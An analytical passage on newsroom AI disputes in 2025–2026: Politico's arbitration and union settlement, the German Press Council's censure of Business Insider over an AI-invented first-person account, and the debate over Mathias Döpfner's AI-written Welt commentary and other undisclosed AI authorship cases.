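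Most of what is public about his reasoning comes from the winning side, but the result is not in dispute. Poynter, an American journalism institute, reported it independently, and Politico's management accepted it. Chief executive Goli Sheikholeslami and global editor-in-chief John Harris told staff, "We respect the decision that was made", according to Ponsford (2025), in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*. They promised to honour the contract, but most of their statement was about competition from technology companies and new AI news products, and they wrote that Politico did "not plan on being left behind".

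Sheikholeslami and Harris did not answer the criticism of the tools' accuracy. They wrote that machines "can scrape and summarise" but cannot build trust with sources, a distinction Döpfner had been making since 2023. The arbitration complicated that distinction, because Politico had used AI tools to summarise and the results were poor.

### What the union won

After the ruling, union leaders and management negotiated over the remedy for months. In May 2026, Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and never to revive Live Summaries. The union's wording implies that Report-Builder was still running at the time, about half a year after the arbitrator found that it breached the contract.

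The union won more in the settlement than the ruling alone had guaranteed. The Communications Workers of America, the guild's parent union, says the decision found that management broke two provisions, one on notice and one on human oversight. Neither provision prohibits AI, and Politico could have complied by giving 60 days' notice, bargaining, and assigning an editor to check the output. American labour law requires the two sides to bargain in good faith but not to agree, so management might then have lawfully launched both tools over the union's objections.

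PEN Guild chair Ariel Wittenberg had described the case in similarly limited terms. In the Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*, she said that Politico had to follow its own ethical standards when it used AI, including its stylebook and corrections policy. "We're not anti-AI," she said on the day of the hearing. The national union's "News Not Slop" campaign, launched days after the ruling, took a harder line. It asked publishers to use AI for "assistance, not for original work creation", which would rule out a tool like Report-Builder even if an editor were involved.

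The union also called the ruling an important precedent for the American news industry. It is a precedent only in a loose sense, because an arbitrator interprets one contract between one employer and one union, and other arbitrators may find the reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it. A newsroom without an AI clause gains little except an example to show its own management. Unions at companies not run by Döpfner also want such protections and have come into conflict with management over AI. Poynter describes a letter from union leaders at The New York Times calling the newspaper's AI policies "woefully inadequate", and a complaint from the Associated Press's union that management had ignored a request to bargain over AI.

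The case also did not test whether Politico's journalists were losing their jobs to AI. The union reported more than 270 members in December 2025 and more than 225 when it announced the settlement, and it did not explain the difference.

Editor and Publisher's *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools* describes a later trial in which some Pro subscribers could access Politico's energy reporting from inside ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot. This raises the oversight problem in a new form, because no Politico editor can check a summary written by a subscriber's own chatbot before the subscriber reads it. Politico also has a stronger case for saying that the text is not its own.

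### The Press Council's censure of Business Insider

In March 2026 the German Press Council, the self-regulatory body of the country's press, publicly censured Business Insider's German site. The site had published a mother's first-person account of working from home with a toddler, but the named author was AI. Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Sylt-Video, KI-Bericht und Schleichwerbung* (2026) calls this a serious breach of the duty of care. The council's complaints committee also found breaches of the duties to be truthful and to correct errors, and thought such cases greatly damaged the media's credibility. The censure carried no fine because the council cannot impose one.

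This is the most authoritative finding against an Axel Springer title over AI in Germany, but it has little bearing on Döpfner's policy. His instruction to use AI and check the results did not authorize employees to invent the mother in the article. The council did not say whether an employee had generated the article or an outsider had deceived the editors.

The second possibility deserves attention because Business Insider's American site had already been fooled by a very similar text. In April 2025 it published two personal essays under the name Margaux Blanchard, one of which said remote work had been good for her as a parent but bad for her as a person. The censured German article has a headline that expresses much the same idea, and it may have been a German version of that essay. But the Press Council's notice names neither the author nor an English original, so the connection is unproven.

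Blanchard was supposedly a freelance journalist. In *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, Tobitt (2025) found her work in at least six publications, much of it quoting people who could not be traced. Jacob Furedi, the editor of a small magazine called Dispatch, had become suspicious when she offered him a report from Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado, which does not exist. After Tobitt's outlet, Press Gazette, raised doubts about both essays, Business Insider removed them within three hours and left a note saying they "didn't meet Business Insider's standards".

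Xpert.Digital unfairly lists the affair among the technical problems that made Axel Springer's employees sceptical of its AI strategy. The essays appeared three months before Döpfner's speech, and the same byline fooled WIRED and the free-expression magazine Index on Censorship, neither of which belongs to Axel Springer. Business Insider can fairly be blamed for publishing personal stories without making sure that the person existed. Software that helps staff write faster does not fix that, and with a fifth fewer employees, the site has fewer people to check.

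The Press Council issued 19 censures at its March meetings. Five went to Bild's website for matters such as identifying people who should have remained anonymous, and none of those five concerned AI.

The council's finding about corrections is more relevant to Döpfner's promises, because he had said that the company would have to apologise for its mistakes. Business Insider's German editors deleted the article, but the council found that they had still breached their duty to correct it. Deleting an article does not tell people who have already read it that it was false. Politico's union had also complained of errors that disappeared without a correction.

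The council's position on labelling was closer to Döpfner's than to his critics'. It considers mandatory labels for AI-generated texts unnecessary because a newsroom is fully responsible for whatever it publishes, however it was made, according to DW's *Germany's media rocked by AI scandal* (2026). The European Union's AI Act similarly exempts publishers from its requirement to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Both positions depend on the human review that the arbitrator had found missing at Politico.

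## Döpfner's AI-written commentary and the dispute over authorship, June to October 2026

On 12 June 2026, Welt published a commentary under Döpfner's name that he said Google's AI had written in full. It attacked the rival newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ) for deleting a politician's guest article that AI appeared to have written. Before this commentary, Döpfner's critics had mostly objected to what he asked of his employees.

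### The article the FAZ deleted

The politician was Mario Voigt, the Christian Democratic premier of Thuringia. The transparency group Frag den Staat had run his speeches and articles through a detection program and concluded that AI had apparently generated most of the text in a large share of them, including a speech in memory of the victims of Nazism. The FAZ asked Voigt's state chancellery whether AI had produced his guest article. According to *»FAZ« löscht Gastbeitrag von Mario Voigt wegen KI-Verdacht* (von Eisenhart Rothe, 2026), the chancellery replied only in general terms, for example that AI was part of everyday work in modern organisations. By 10 June the newspaper had withdrawn the article and published the reply.

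The program's verdict is weak evidence on its own, because detectors can mistake formulaic human writing for AI output, and political speeches are often formulaic. Gärtner (2026), in *Unendlich leer*, joked that premiers have staff pack such phrases for them like a school lunch, with or without AI. But he also reported a more serious problem. Voigt's article on the dangers of smartphones for children quoted three scholars, and Frag den Staat could not find any of the quotations in their books or online writing. The scholars may have said these things elsewhere, but unless Voigt could show where, the FAZ would have had good reason to withdraw the article even if he had written every word himself.

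### What Döpfner asked the AI to write

Döpfner said he had told an AI to write a polemical attack on the FAZ, according to DW's *AI scandal rocks the German media* (2026). The resulting commentary called the deletion a "desperate attempt from the stagecoach-lobby to ban the automobile". It also described the affair as a "post-moral crusade", Fromm reported in *Text ohne Autor* (2026) in the Berlin daily taz. Fromm pointed out that Döpfner had once fought Google, whose AI he was now using.

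It is less clear when readers learned of the AI's role. DW does not specify whether the commentary itself mentioned it or Döpfner revealed it separately. It was public by 15 June, when *Nehmt den Boomern das Internet weg* (Grimberg, 2026) discussed the case in taz. Readers knew of the AI's role from the start if the commentary disclosed it, but if the disclosure came afterwards, Döpfner misled his first readers for up to three days, even if he had always meant to tell them.

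Döpfner's claim that AI wrote 100 percent of the text also needs some qualification, because he chose the target, the position and the tone. The AI supplied the wording and perhaps the comparisons, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the argument was already in his instructions. The experiment therefore showed that AI could write a polemic to order, but not that it could decide what Welt should tell its readers about the FAZ.

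The stagecoach comparison does not fit because the FAZ had not tried to ban AI. It removed an article after the author's office would not say plainly how it had produced the text. A better objection would have been that the FAZ could have left the article online with a note and let readers judge it, although the editors would have needed a plain answer from the chancellery to write an accurate note.

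### Casdorff and Wildberger

A few hours after the first reports on Döpfner's commentary, the Berlin newspaper Tagesspiegel relieved Stephan-Andreas Casdorff, its former editor-in-chief and publisher, of his duties with immediate effect, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Langjähriger "Tagesspiegel"-Chefredakteur und Herausgeber Casdorff wegen KI-Nutzung beurlaubt* (2026). Casdorff had used AI to write opinion pieces without telling readers. "I should have made that clear," he said in his apology. The newspaper suspended his columns until further notice and took several of them offline while it examined them.

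Tagesspiegel's editors said its guidelines applied to everyone and required authors to weigh the information, make the judgements and write the text themselves. Casdorff had therefore broken his employer's rules and concealed the AI's role. Döpfner, by contrast, ran his company and had told its employees in 2025 that readers did not need to know when a reporter used AI. He also disclosed his own use of AI voluntarily, whereas Casdorff admitted his only after it had become a scandal.

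Kammer (2026), in *FAS nimmt Gastbeitrag von Digitalminister offline*, reports the next case. The FAZ's Sunday edition took down a guest article by the federal digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, after an investigation by the weekly Die Zeit found that he had apparently let AI write speeches and articles. The business daily Handelsblatt had already responded to the findings. Wildberger's ministry saw nothing wrong and called AI a supporting tool.

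### Should readers judge only the text?

On the morning the commentary appeared, Deutschlandfunk's *Döpfner verteidigt KI-Gebrauch in politischen Texten* (2026) reported that Döpfner had defended using AI to write political texts. The lines DW and Fromm quote from the commentary contain more ridicule than argument, but one can piece together a serious argument for his position from what he told employees the year before. He said then that an error made with AI counted like any other, and that using AI needed no more explanation than using Google. On this view, readers should judge a text by its content, and the person who signs it matters because they answer for it.

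Ghostwriting is the best support for this view. Grimberg suggested that many articles should carry a notice that aides or press officers may have contributed. If a minister can sign what a speechwriter has written, it is hard to see why using AI should be a scandal in itself. Readers of a minister's article mostly want to know the government's position, and the minister has to stand by it whoever wrote it. But a speechwriter at least knows where a quotation came from, which matters in Voigt's case.

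The comparison helps Casdorff much less, because readers expect a newspaper columnist to have done the thinking. Döpfner's case is somewhere in between. His opinion of the FAZ was newsworthy because he runs a competing publisher, and he could express it honestly in words he had not written. But Welt published the text as commentary, and much of what commentary offers readers is the author's reasoning.

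Another defence came from the left-wing weekly Jungle World, where Viol (2026) argued in *Der Geist in der Maschine* that human authorship guarantees neither quality nor truth, a point he said AI's defenders at Axel Springer had failed to make. His example was a report by the public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk about a shop selling "modest fashion" for Muslim women. One of the owners compared women to mobile phones and their clothing to a protective case, and the reporters did not challenge him. Viol noted that even ChatGPT had criticised the report for this. He thought that critics who demanded "real" journalism from real people were judging texts by who wrote them instead of by their content.

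Viol is right that a human byline proves little. But one bad television report shows only that AI could find the faults afterwards, not that it would have done better. Viol did not endorse what Casdorff had done. He agreed with taz's media editor, Ann-Kathrin Leclère, that journalists attack the basis of their own profession when they let machines check and weigh facts for them or write whole opinion pieces.

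### Which objections apply to Döpfner?

Vera Katzenberger, a media researcher at Leipzig University, told DW that people buy newspapers for the expertise and perspectives of particular authors. If AI generates an opinion piece and nobody discloses this, she said, "the public could well see that as deception." She was talking about Casdorff, whose case she considered especially serious. Her objection applies only to undisclosed use, so it would not cover Döpfner's experiment if the disclosure appeared with the text. It does cover his broader view that reporters need not mention AI, since readers can't object to AI use they don't know about.

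Katzenberger also objected that commentaries help people form their own opinions, while AI has no values, political position or sense of responsibility. Disclosing that AI wrote a commentary answers this only in part, because readers can then discount it but still don't learn what a person would have concluded after thinking the matter through. Döpfner, however, did have a political position and was responsible for the text, since he told the AI to attack the FAZ and signed the result. The objection would be much stronger if he had asked the AI what to think of Voigt's article and published whatever it answered.

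Leclère's objection applies whether or not the use of AI is disclosed, because it concerns what happens to journalism as an occupation when software does the central part of the work.

In *Endlich ich!*, Lobe (2026) attributed the uproar over Voigt and Döpfner to the hurt pride of authors, who had discovered that anyone could now produce an editorial with freely available programs. He argued that real journalism goes beyond AI's imitation of balanced debate and takes the courage to be individual.

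Lobe's point is also awkward for Döpfner, who since 2023 had counted on commentary, exclusives and investigations to keep their value. If a chatbot can produce a commentary good enough for Welt to publish under the chief executive's name, commentary seems a less reliable way for a publisher to keep its readers. Döpfner could answer that the value lay in his opinion and that the AI only wrote it up. But a publisher who believed that would need fewer people to write commentaries, which is the sort of consequence the unions had feared from the start. The experiment does not show that Axel Springer planned to replace its commentators.

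A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of The New York Times, has criticised media companies that leave the writing and publishing of articles to AI, according to *Wie kann man die KI füttern, ohne selbst gefressen zu werden?* (Schuler, 2026). He apparently did not mean Döpfner in particular. He gave the example of a reporter who instead used AI to search millions of images of bomb craters in Gaza, then examined the remaining ones personally. The reporter used AI to narrow down the evidence before deciding what it meant, whereas Döpfner started from the conclusion and left AI to argue for it.

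### Why the Press Council does not require labels

The German Press Council's rejection of compulsory labels follows from how it handles complaints. DW reports that when the council assesses a complaint, it does not matter who created the article or with what tools. An invented quotation breaches the duty of care whether a reporter or a program invented it. A practical advantage of this approach is that a newsroom cannot use a label as an excuse for failing to check an article.

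This supports Döpfner's view that someone has to answer for a text, but the council's reasoning concerns faults in an article, which are only part of the dispute. Katzenberger would have objected to Casdorff's columns even if they were accurate and well argued, because readers believed Casdorff had written them. The council does accept that AI-generated articles can seriously breach the duty to be truthful, and it censured Business Insider for such a breach in March. But that article described the life of a mother whom AI had made up, whereas Casdorff exists and may well have held the opinions he published. It is an open question whether his byline alone would count as untruthful.

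Katzenberger wanted more than the council requires. She said anyone submitting an article should disclose whether and how they had used AI, and that editors could not rely on the author's word alone. She did not want newsrooms to reject AI altogether, which she called illusory, and she admitted that the line between acceptable support and AI authorship was becoming blurred. This blurring is the main difficulty with a labelling rule. If the rule covered every use, a label might mean only that the reporter had used AI to check the spelling, and readers would learn very little about whether the reporter or the AI had done the thinking.

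### The unions and Döpfner in the autumn

DW's account of the affair quotes neither the Deutscher Journalisten-Verband (DJV) nor the dju, and it is uncertain whether either union replied to Döpfner directly. The DJV did take a position that conflicts with his. In *Gastbeitrag made by KI?*, it advised newsrooms to reject politicians' guest articles if they suspected AI had written them. It was responding to a report in Der Spiegel about articles by the economy minister, Katherina Reiche. The advice would spare editors the embarrassment of deleting an article later, but suspicion is a weak reason to reject one when detection programs make mistakes. Asking the politician first, as the FAZ did, is fairer.

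In September Döpfner gave the German news agency dpa a long interview that also covered how AI would change journalism and Axel Springer's purchase of the British newspaper The Telegraph. He said journalists should research and not educate (Knauth, 2026, *Springer-Chef Döpfner*). He thought parts of the media had moved too far from their audience and called for a self-critical debate about lost trust. He said curiosity should come first, and that journalists could comment as provocatively or polemically as they liked once they had found out what was going on (Knauth, 2026, *Springer-Chef Döpfner über Medien*).

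Preaching may well have reduced readers' trust in newspapers, but that does not answer Katzenberger's concern, since readers can resent both a lecture and finding out that a columnist did not write it. Döpfner's description of good commentary is sensible, but it is a demanding standard for a text he had commissioned as a polemic, although he may have looked into the Voigt case himself before he instructed the AI.

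By October there was more evidence that AI had become a normal tool in German newsrooms. *Umfrage von Correctiv und journalist* (2026), a survey of nearly 130 media workers by an investigative newsroom and a trade magazine, found that around 80 percent used AI regularly. This gives some support to Döpfner's claim that resisting AI is pointless, though the survey was small. But regular use includes transcription and research, which the DJV had never opposed, and the figure does not show how many journalists let AI write their opinions.

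The dju was more concerned with who makes the rules. Its federal managing director, Danica Bensmail, said that AI "may only be used to the extent" that newsrooms and publishers had agreed in binding form, according to *Grenzen der KI im Journalismus* (2026) in Menschen Machen Medien, Verdi's media magazine. She said that managers who used AI without rules, or ignored existing agreements, devalued journalists' work. The article used the publisher DuMont as its example, and Bensmail's demand did not name Axel Springer. DuMont had announced in August that it would close a company supplying local pages to the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger, with the loss of more than 50 jobs. Media reports suggested that AI had played a part in the decision.

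Bensmail's demand conflicts with Döpfner's top-down introduction of his policy in 2025. The demand goes further than the DJV's non-binding principles of 2023 and resembles the enforceable contract that the PEN Guild already had at Politico. Such an agreement could limit what managers at Bild and Welt require of their reporters. It would probably not have stopped the June commentary unless it also covered opinion pieces by people outside the newsroom, including the chief executive.
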